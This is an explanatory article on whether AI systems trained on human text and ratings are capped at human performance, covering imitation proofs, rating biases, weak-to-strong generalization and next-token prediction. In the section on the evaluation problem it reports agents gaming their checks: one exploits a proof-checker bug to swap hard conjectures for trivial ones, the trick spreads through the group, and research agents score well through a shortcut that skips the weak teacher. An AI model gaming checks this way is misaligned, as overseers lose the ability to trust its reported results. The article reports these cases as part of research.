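# Is AI limited to human-level performance? Human data, training targets and natural selection

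## What "human level" means and how machines are trained

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn much of what they can do from people. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is first trained to predict human writing, and its developers then refine it, often with answers and ratings from other people. Programs that recognise images learn from photographs that people have labelled. Whether such systems can outperform people depends on how they are trained and on what "better than people" means, since people differ widely in ability.

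If a machine learns from people, how could it become better than they are? An apprentice who copies a master perfectly ends up as good as the master, and it isn't obvious where any further skill would come from. Surprisingly little had been written about this question when the economist Tom Cunningham took it up in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). The question is hard partly because three separate things might hold a machine at the human level: its data, its designers and the task itself.

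A model trained only on human output may lack the data it needs to do better than humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, discusses two versions of this worry. A "data wall" is a shortage that occurs when models grow faster than the world's supply of new, high-quality training material. An "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. A data wall would slow progress at whatever level models had reached by then, above or below human level, so only an abstraction barrier would tie the limit to what people have already thought.

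For centuries, people have built machines that outperform their builders, so the designers' own ability is not a general limit on what they can build. Cunningham dates machines matching the best people to 1642 for arithmetic, the year of Pascal's calculator, and to 1997 for chess. A narrower worry remains, because designers have to specify what counts as good performance, and it's less clear how they could do that for work they can't judge.

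The task itself can also limit performance. In noughts and crosses, perfect play on both sides ends in a draw, and most adults can learn to play perfectly, so no machine can do better than they do. No machine can call a fair coin correctly more than 50% of the time on average. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to every system, however intelligent: measurements have finite precision, experiments on living organisms take time, and some problems can't be solved by any algorithm. In some tasks, human opinion determines the right answer. Cunningham argues that a sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so a computer that disagrees with readers is wrong.

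### How training works

Modern AI systems gain most of their abilities through training rather than from rules that developers write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, deep learning. A network of simple connected units processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the output is wrong. The training target, the quantity that training pushes up or down, determines what counts as wrong. The main training methods differ chiefly in that target.

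In **pretraining**, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. Given the words "The capital of Switzerland is", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the text continues with "Bern", the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Bern", which is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce this penalty, then repeats the process for each following piece of text. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if a web page wrongly continues with "Zurich", training makes "Zurich" a little more likely in that context.

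**Imitation learning** means training a system to reproduce demonstrators' outputs without scoring how good those outputs are. Pretraining loosely fits this definition, with the people who wrote the training text as the demonstrators. A closer fit is the later stage in which a company pays people to write good replies to sample requests, such as a request for a letter of complaint to a landlord, and trains the model to predict those replies. Cunningham points out that this changes whom the model imitates. Most benchmark scores improve, but the paid writers are usually not specialists, so the model may become worse at conveying specialist knowledge.

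**Reinforcement learning** does not require demonstrations. The system tries different actions, and training makes those that earned higher scores more likely. *ReSyn* (2026), which applies the method to reasoning problems, describes a typical round. The model generates several candidate solutions to a question, and a checker scores each one 1 or 0. An update to the weights then raises the probability of the correct solutions and lowers that of the others. For example, if the question is 17 × 24 and three of eight attempts arrive at 408, those three become more likely, regardless of the method used. If all eight fail, the round provides no information about how to adjust the weights.

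The result then depends on where the score comes from. For chatbots it has often come from people, who compare or rate answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as the reward, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard is still human, but Cunningham notes that it has moved from how people write to how they judge writing. These can differ, because most people can recognise a persuasive speech or a handsome picture that they could never have produced.

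A **verifiable reward** is a score from a check that needs no human opinion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as examples a proof checker such as Lean, which tests each step of a mathematical argument, the automatic tests that programmers run on their code, and the win or loss at the end of a game. Such checks can fail. If a program is supposed to sort lists but is tested on only three, it can pass by storing the three right answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as less noisy than human ratings but usually narrow in the quality they capture, and treats the two methods as complements. For example, a test that checks a program's output doesn't measure whether a colleague could read the code.

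*Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, a later essay by Cunningham (2026), distinguishes language models trained with human judgement as the standard of truth, which have rarely gone beyond human experts, from models trained directly against the world, which can add to what people know. Cunningham calls this a continuum, and current systems fall along it because developers apply several methods to the same model in turn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used. Saying that a current language model "was trained on human text" is therefore true but leaves out a growing part of its training.

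A trained model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software draws from among them. The **sampling temperature**, which is set after training, controls how strongly that draw favours the most probable answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Switzerland gives Bern 60%, Zurich 30% and Geneva 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software draws in those proportions, so the answer is wrong 40% of the time. At other temperatures above zero, it raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, which gives Bern 78%, Zurich 20% and Geneva 2% after rescaling. Near zero, the answer is almost always Bern. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so its score can change considerably without any further learning.

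### Better than which people?

A test score is at "human level" only relative to some point in the human performance distribution, the spread of people's scores on the task. Cunningham cites scores on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, of about 40% for a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that scores 65% is far above or far below human level, depending on which of the two it is compared with.

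Published comparisons are often vague on this point or include no human scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports that introduced tests for models working with both images and text. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and just one of those stated how long its human participants had. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that baselines often come from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They propose grading difficulty by the share of the world's population that could succeed, on a logarithmic scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten can solve a level 1 problem and one in a hundred a level 2 problem. No one has tested a sample of the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from the groups for which data exist, and the scale's accuracy depends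 on that extrapolation.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human mental abilities, have the same problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares machines with a "well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, working under the same conditions as the machine. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out an earlier Google DeepMind scheme that counts only adults who have the skill in question. It calls a system "Competent" at the 50th percentile of that group, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. For rare skills, the choice of group decides the result. Most adults cannot read Catalan, so almost any translation program beats the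 median adult at it, but beating the median Catalan speaker is harder.

Percentiles still compare the machine with one person at a time. Cunningham defines four grades of "superhuman" that also account for what people know collectively. All four use the mean squared error, which is the squared gap between an answer and the truth, averaged over the questions. In the formulas below, *a* is the true answer, *h*ᵢ is person *i*'s answer, *n* is the number of people, and E is the average over all questions.

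Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each answer two questions, and the true answer to both is 100. Ann says 90 and 130, Ben says 120 and 100, and Cat says 105 and 85. Ann's squared errors are 100 and 900, so her mean squared error is 500. Ben's is 200 and Cat's is 125.

| Grade | The model's error must not exceed | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error | (1/*n*) Σᵢ E[(*a* − *h*ᵢ)²] | 275 |
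| Medium | the error of the average answer | E[(*a* − (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*ᵢ)²] | 25 |
| Strong | the best individual's error | minᵢ E[(*a* − *h*ᵢ)²] | 125 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best answer to each question | E[minᵢ (*a* − *h*ᵢ)²] | 12.5 |

The average of the three answers is 105 on both questions, which gives the error of 25. The 12.5 comes from Cat's 105 on the first question and Ben's perfect 100 on the second. Suppose a model has learned to give the average answer. Its error of 25 is much lower than Ann's, Ben's or Cat's, though the model has no information that they lacked. It also passes the medium grade, since a tie is enough, but fails the super-strong one.

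In this example the medium grade is harder than the strong one, but different numbers could reverse that. Averaging helped because the three people erred in different directions. If they had said 130, 120 and 110 to both questions, the average answer would have been 120, with an error of 400, compared with 100 for Cat alone.

The two highest grades differ only in how they choose the person to beat. The strong standard uses the best person overall for every question. The super-strong standard uses the best person on each question, chosen with knowledge of the true answers, which nobody consulting Ann, Ben and Cat would have. This makes the test severe and, in one respect, artificial. If a thousand people guess at a number, someone will get it right by luck, so the standard becomes harder to meet as the crowd grows, even when nobody knows more. It can be impossible to beat where human opinion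 settles the truth. If a majority vote decides whether a post breaks a website's rules, someone in the majority is right every time, and a machine can at best tie. Cunningham holds that imitation can easily reach the first three grades, and regards the fourth as the interesting question.

Genewein and colleagues use two reference points that are much further apart. They define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, but that level is slightly different because it refers to the median of people who already have the skill. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, is not an ASI because it excels at only one task.

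The group that Genewein and colleagues have in mind is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. An ASI would have to outperform that group reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. This is generally a higher bar than the super-strong grade, which only selects among answers that individuals reached on their own, because experts who work together can correct one another and reach an answer that none of them would have found alone. A system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, without surpassing them, would fall in the wide range between the median person and this group, and Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

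## The case that human data and human judgement set a ceiling

The case for a ceiling is strongest for pure imitation, because a short proof supports it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model can "transcend" its demonstrators, meaning score higher than the best individual demonstrator. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that a model can't do this if it imitates them perfectly and draws its answers in the proportions it has learned.

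Suppose *k* experts supply the training answers, and each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern in it. On average, the prediction penalty used in pretraining is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A fully trained model therefore gives each answer the average of the probabilities with which the experts give it:

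*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

Here *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *f̄* is the model. Each answer earns some reward, and R is the expected reward over all questions. To compute an expected reward, one multiplies each answer's probability by its reward and adds up the results, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

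R(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ R(*f*ᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(*f*ᵢ)

The imitator gets the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it.

Ann, Ben and Cat, from the earlier example, had mean squared errors of 500, 200 and 125. A model that imitated the three perfectly would answer the first question with 90, 120 or 105, each a third of the time, and the second with 130, 100 or 85. Its mean squared error would be 275, the average of theirs and more than twice Cat's. The model that gave their average answer had an error of 25, but it wasn't copying them, since nobody answered 105 to the second question.

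More human text or a larger network would not help this imitator, because it already has unlimited amounts of both. The assumption of equal sampling matters more. If Cat wrote most of the answers to the first question and Ben most of the answers to the second, the imitator would favour the best answer to each, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues accept that it might then beat all three people. People do tend to write about what they know, though many also write about subjects they know little about. A low sampling temperature, which favours the most common answer, can also let a model exceed the proposition's limit. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caution that removing people's errors is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert, so something like the abstraction barrier could still apply.

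### Human ratings as the standard

Developers also train models using people's ratings as the reward. A model trained this way no longer has to reproduce the average of what people do, and Proposition 1 doesn't apply. The limit then depends on what the raters can notice. In *The Impossible Backhand*, Dubach describes mistaking an AI-generated clip of a tennis match for real footage. A colleague who had played competitively as a junior said that nobody hits a backhand like that. If every rater misses the error, as Dubach did, the clip gets top ratings and training doesn't correct the backhand.

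Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, turns this worry into a general theory. The theory treats everything that people supply, including labels, rankings, demonstrations and written text, as a channel through which a model learns about the truth. Three kinds of error enter that channel:

- Annotation noise is random. A tired rater gives an essay 6 out of 10 on Monday and would have given it 8 on Tuesday.
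- Preference distortion is systematic. Raters might always add a point for a confident tone.
- Semantic compression is the loss that occurs when people put things into words. A coach's written account of a backhand leaves out most of the movement, so two different strokes can fit the same description.

The main theorem concerns excess risk, which is how much worse a model performs than the best model of its kind could. According to the theorem, excess risk stays above a positive minimum, however much data and computing power the developers use, if three assumptions hold: all information about the truth reaches the model through people, training finds a model that fits the human signal as well as possible, and no model that fits the human signal best also fits the truth best. The third assumption is very close to the conclusion, because it already implies that perfect training on human signals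 misses the truth. The theorem therefore can't show that a particular task has such a minimum.

A version based on information theory has more content. It uses the data-processing inequality:

I(*Y*\*; Θ) ≤ I(*Y*\*; *S*)

Here *Y*\* is the truth, *S* is the human signal, Θ is the trained model, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing a signal can't add information about its source. Suppose raters approve both sound proofs and proofs with a gap too subtle for them to notice, and 30% of the approved proofs have such a gap. A learner with no other way to tell them apart can do no better than to call them all sound, and it will be wrong on 30% of them however many more ratings of the same kind it gets.

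Not every human error creates this kind of floor. Random errors cancel out if there are enough ratings and the model predicts their mean. A systematic bias does harm only when it changes which answer ranks first, so a preference for confident answers does no harm on questions where the best answer is also the most confident one. Rodriguez Dominguez overlooks this condition in the version of the theorem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, inferring a loss merely because the bias is larger for some models than for others.

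Signals that don't come from people can lower the floor, and they remove it if they supply everything the human signal lacks. Rodriguez Dominguez gives running a program and looking up documents as examples. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also criticises human data because he prefers learning from the world. Ratings generated by another model are less useful in Rodriguez Dominguez's theory, because they can average out noise but add no fundamentally new information about the truth.

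The paper's experiments add little to the argument. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, human-derived scores identified the correct one of two solutions 69.6% of the time. Adding a non-human signal raised this to 100%, but that signal was whether the solution matched the answer key, so success was certain in advance. In another test, three small models learned from 1,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies and then predicted other human choices with 39.9% to 44.1% accuracy, worse than a coin toss. Mixing in a language model's scores brought this to only 44.0% to 46.5% at best. The test measured what people preferred, so it couldn't detect a gap between preference and truth. For two of the three models, accuracy also kept rising as the training set grew from 2,000 to 16,000 comparisons, so the results don't yet show a floor on error.

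Studies of raters provide better evidence of distortion. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and found that this skewed how many factual errors people perceived. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and they offer preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that many rating forms make them choose even when they are unsure. An "unsure" option would fix part of that, and careful experts would presumably fix more, so much of the error in today's ratings comes from how companies collect them rather than from limits on what people can judge.

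### The pull towards the typical

A separate worry is that training on human material pulls a model's output towards the middle of the human range and away from the top. Dubach gives a popular version of this argument, in which language models produce the most probable continuation and probable means average. But a probable answer need not be a mediocre one. The most probable answer to a question about the Swiss capital is Bern, which is correct. Research does support two narrower worries, about raters' taste and about models that learn from other models' output.

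Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters favour familiar text. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each reply has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request with equal correctness ratings. They then computed the probability that a pretrained language model assigned to each reply, as a measure of how typical it was. The more typical replies tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. To measure the size of the effect, the researchers described the rating as a sum:

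*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y*|*x*) + noise

Here *r*_true is the true usefulness of reply *y* to request *x*, π_ref is the pretrained model's probability for the reply, and α is the weight of typicality. The estimate of α was 0.57, give or take 0.07, and 0.65 with a second pretrained model. The 0.57 is a coefficient fitted to people's ratings, and it doesn't mean that typicality makes up 57% of anything. Dubach incorrectly cites it as the weight in a trained reward function.

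Training can magnify this preference. Developers usually penalise a model for departing too far from its pretrained version, and β is the strength of that penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that, among equally useful replies, the best strategy for earning reward is to raise each pretrained probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescale. This is equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature to 1/γ. If α and β are both 0.57, γ is 2, which matches the temperature of 0.5 in the earlier Swiss capital example. With the same α and a β of only 0.1, γ is 6.7. If three equally good jokes had pretrained probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the first would then rise to about 99%.

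When the jokes are equally good, we lose variety but not quality. Quality hits a ceiling only if raters also mark down unusual work that is better. The formula implies that they do, because an unusual reply wins only if its extra usefulness outweighs the penalty for being unusual. A strange but superior proof can therefore lose to a more familiar one.

Much of the variety survives training, however. If someone asks a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, it may tell the same joke every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead asked for five jokes with their probabilities, and got five different ones. In creative writing, such prompts raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. The preference for typical text therefore changes a model's usual output more than it limits the range of text the model can produce.

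*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites results by Liu that attribute the narrowing to training on preferences, while training on demonstrations preserved diversity. After preference training, all the answers to a given question had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. On a factual question, this is a fault only if the shared answer is wrong. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models are too varied for the task, and that training on suitable examples can correct both too little and too much variety.

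Replacing human judges with models doesn't remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges also favour text that is easy for them to predict. It also notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and that raising the sampling temperature increases incoherence more than originality. Some preference for typical text is therefore good judgement.

Rare material can also disappear when models train on the output of earlier models, a process called model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. In Dubach's summary of their finding, the rare cases in the tails of the distribution disappear first, and the output then converges on a narrow range. Sampling alone can remove rare cases. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses an unusual method of proof, and a perfect imitator generates 1,000 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none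 of them uses the method, and a new model trained only on those texts would then have no examples of it. Later generations of models can't recover what is missing, so the losses add up.

If the original human texts stay in the training data alongside the generated ones, so does the unusual proof. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models avoided collapse when generated data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it, and Genewein and colleagues list this result among several successful uses of generated data. Developers can also have a model spend extra computation improving its answers and then train the next model on the improved versions, which are no longer a random sample of the first model's usual output. Model collapse is a risk of careless training on generated text, so it doesn't set a general ceiling.

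Developers have a reason to run that risk, because human text is limited. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable new text could run out this decade, though video may last longer. Simulations and records of models' own interactions can supply more data, and they think this data might grow quickly enough that the shortage slows progress without stopping it.

### Judging and teaching beyond one's own ability

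People can often recognise better work than they can produce, which counters the argument from human judgement. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute or two, while solving it may take an hour. If a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones people prefer, it can become better at the task than any of its judges. The OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that several proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on judging work being easier than producing it. For example, people could use models to criticise other models' answers, or to divide a hard problem into parts that a person can check.

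Human ratings can improve a model only as long as people can tell better work from slightly worse work. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code. A person can't reliably judge whether such a program is safe or does what the user intended.

Could a model learn more from a teacher than the teacher knows? Burns and colleagues wanted to study people supervising systems that are much smarter than they are, but no such systems were available. They substituted a small model for the human teacher and a large model for the superhuman student. The experiment had three steps:

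1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and recorded its score.
2. The small model labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

The result is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

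If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher, including its errors, would get a PGR of 0.

The students consistently beat their teachers. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a much weaker, GPT-2-level model. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's. Results were much poorer for predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the task that matters most for reinforcement learning from human feedback. No method worked consistently in every setting.

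Burns and colleagues suggest that the student succeeds because it already has most of the relevant ability from pretraining. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the student's abilities the task requires, and a somewhat unreliable teacher can do that.

That explanation also limits what the experiment can show about a human ceiling. GPT-4 was pretrained on a vast amount of text by people who were good at these tasks, a problem that Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage", so it did not have to go beyond what people had written to outperform its small teacher. In Rodriguez Dominguez's terms, the labels were a narrow channel, but the pretraining data gave the student a second, much wider human channel. Burns and colleagues also point out that future models will probably be very good at imitating people, so they may copy a human teacher's mistakes more easily than GPT-4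 copied a small model's.

Later research has confirmed the effect but also shown that it can be fragile. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves mathematically that a student can beat its teacher in a simplified setting. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) examined cases where the test material differs from what the teacher learned on. When tested on degraded photographs, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types of degradation. This matters for the ceiling because a system working beyond human ability would often face problems unlike those its human teachers had mastered.

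The largest improvement came when AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Within five days, and at a cost of about $18,000, they reached 0.97, which means the student did almost as well as it would have with correct labels.

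The methods transferred less well. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming; one worked on both, and the other failed on programming. They also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise.

Another problem with treating 0.97 as evidence against the ceiling is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels, even though they couldn't see the labels themselves. The student learned from a weak teacher, but the agents used these scores to guide their search for a good way to train it. Nobody could build such a server for questions that people can't answer.

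### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues call the general form of this difficulty the "Evaluation Problem". Training a system to exceed human ability in all areas requires plentiful feedback that covers general intelligence, not just a few tasks, and remains accurate when the work is better than anything people can produce. Comparison with human solutions fails at that level, and people can't inspect outputs fast enough to provide the feedback themselves.

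Automated checks avoid the need for human judgement, but designers mostly build them to assess behaviour they anticipate. A system under strong pressure to score well may find behaviour the designers didn't anticipate. On the mathematics task in Wen and colleagues' study, for example, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, and the agents relied on this to score well without using the weak teacher.

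Genewein and colleagues describe a more elaborate case from 2026. Paglieri and colleagues had a group of agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A proof checker doesn't have the limits of a human rater, but a faulty one can reward a model that hasn't solved the problem it was given.

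Genewein and colleagues see two ways forward, neither of which yet solves the problem. One is to generate tests automatically, for example by having one system set problems for another, or by having systems compete in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. It isn't clear how to assemble a practical set of such tests that would measure general intelligence. The other is to reward progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. This doesn't require a human to supply a reference answer, but discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy.

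## The case that predicting human text takes more than human ability

In pretraining, a language model is scored on how much probability it gives to the exact words a particular person wrote, not on whether it can write something a person might have written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that this can take more ability than writing the text did. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) His claim challenges the argument for a ceiling, which assumes that a model can at best copy human writing faithfully.

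One of the essay's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A line is easy to write if you choose the primes first. You pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A model predicts text from left to right, so it has to find a factor of 8633 to predict what comes next. Trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, because 89 is the 24th prime. A computer can still multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method could recover them from the product on existing computers.

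The prediction penalty keeps falling as the model's arithmetic improves. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model predicts each number in one step. The smaller factor of 8633 must be below 93, which leaves 24 primes. If the model spreads its probability evenly over them, its penalty is the natural logarithm of 24, or about 3.18. A model that uses divisibility rules can rule out 2 and 5 because 8633 ends in 3, and can rule out 3 because the digits add up to 20. That leaves 21 primes and a penalty of 3.04. A model that can factor the number gets close to zero, whether or not the person who wrote the list could factor it.

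Yudkowsky makes the same point with hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of characters. A good hash function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Someone who publishes a hash followed by the original text only has to compute the function, but a model that predicts the text from the hash has to reverse it. Producing a realistic pair would be much easier, because the model could choose the text first and then compute its hash.

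Lists like these are rare, but ordinary writing has the same structure whenever authors report something they measured or witnessed. Scientists write the results section of a paper after the experiment, while a model has to predict it from the text before it. In *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, one of the online replies to readers of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a medical report that breaks off just before a patient's ammonia level. The doctor only had to write down the laboratory result, but a model has to guess whether it was "elevated" or "normal". Over many reports, the model can lower its average penalty by inferring patients' conditions from their symptoms more accurately.

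These examples are consistent with Proposition 1, which limits a perfect imitator to the average score of its demonstrators. The people who wrote the list of primes score perfectly on the question "what are the factors of 8633?" because they knew the factors before they wrote down the product. They might have failed if given only the product. Written answers can therefore be better than the answers their writers would give if asked, and a perfect imitator would match the written answers.

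Training on text that contains mistakes can also reward ability. Suppose a pupil always writes that 7 × 8 is 54. A model that predicts the 54 has learned something about the pupil, and it may also have learned that the answer is 56, which it needs to predict what other people write. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, errors included, without being prone to those errors herself.

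People also put text online that no person composed. Chess programs play far better than any human, and files of their games against one another are easy to find. Training a model to predict the next move in these files rewards it for choosing moves as strong as the program's. This is evidence that web text contains more than human ability, though that ability already existed in another machine.

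In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another of the book's online replies, Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that doesn't depend on another machine's ability. They imagine a model trained on texts written up to 1601 that has to predict the positions of Mars in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, and a model that can predict when gets a lower penalty. Training would therefore reward a model for discovering the laws of planetary motion, even though Brahe never discovered them himself.

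### Is the task harder than being human?

Yudkowsky concluded that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and called this a mathematical truth. In the comments on his essay, one critic agreed that the task doesn't stop at human level but rejected the comparison, because human brains also predict what the senses will report next, and that task has no upper limit either. The critic's example was a friend who had analysed the particle collisions in which physicists detected the Higgs boson, which is also a form of predicting observations. On the critic's view, doing either task perfectly would require understanding everything that can be understood, which is harder than ordinary human life.

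Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being an actual human isn't enough to do GPT's task. Another commenter restated this as a claim about training, that once a model reaches human ability, further improvement still lowers its penalty. The objection doesn't refute this version, which also counters the argument that models must stop at the human level because people wrote the text. But it doesn't establish how far any particular model will improve.

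*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with brains to answer people who dismiss the models as mere predictors. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when a prediction is wrong. If the theory is right, people came to understand the world in a broadly similar way to language models.

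### People and models at the same task

By 2022, language models were better than people at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in random passages from the web, showing them the correct token after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. On the same dataset, GPT-3 got 56% right, and a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's weights beat every participant. Practice seemed to help little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

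The players were at some disadvantage because they hadn't studied how the models' vocabulary splits words into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

Pretraining also rewards accurate probabilities, not just a correct first guess. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so in a second game the researchers showed 54 people two candidates at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the ratios between these answers to estimate the probability a person gave to the real token. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and a player thinks one wrong token is half as likely as the right one and the other is a quarter as likely. The player's probability for the right token is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%.

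People again did worse than GPT-2 small. This result is less reliable than the first because players could choose from only 11 fixed probabilities, some found the scoring hard to understand, and the method penalises anyone who is bad at expressing confidence as a number.

A more recent experiment used single characters instead of tokens. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) showed 184 volunteers the first 70 characters of a news sentence and had them guess the rest one character at a time. They converted the number of guesses into bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely characters. After dropping the worst 65% of sessions, they estimated at most 1.20 bits for people. The best language models scored about 0.7 on the same sentences, which came from articles published after the models' training data ended.

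The size of this gap depends heavily on whose sessions are counted. The human figure is 1.83 bits when only 30 suspicious sessions are removed. It is 0.33 for the best tenth of sessions, well below the models' score, but those sessions probably include lucky guesses and perhaps some cheating, since participants reported that they could look the sentences up online. Counting guesses also gives only a range, because it doesn't show what probabilities people had in mind. For the sessions that Lavreniuk and colleagues kept, the range is 0.60 to 1.20 bits, which includes the models' 0.7. The 2022 guessing game is therefore stronger evidence that models predict text better than people do.

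The models' advantage may be mostly memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where a reader can predict "Tupelo" only by having come across the fact and remembered it. An English-speaking child has met at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while some models have trained on 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models can also recall a word exactly after thousands of others, which readers can't. Reading times offer some preliminary support for this explanation. They indicate that models predict proper names much better than readers do, and that the gap is wider for larger models.

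*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise cautions that the models in the 2022 experiment may have won by storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still plan poorly. Shlegeris and colleagues themselves point out that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 despite being worse at predicting text. To write coherently, you need only one reasonable continuation, but to predict well you need a probability for every plausible one. The experiments therefore support Yudkowsky's narrower claim, since models kept improving with training after they had passed people at the task, but they don't show that a model can discover a law that Brahe missed.

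### What a network of limited size learns

Training may reward an ability that the network never acquires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Such a model can often predict the next position from patterns in earlier positions without learning the law that explains them.

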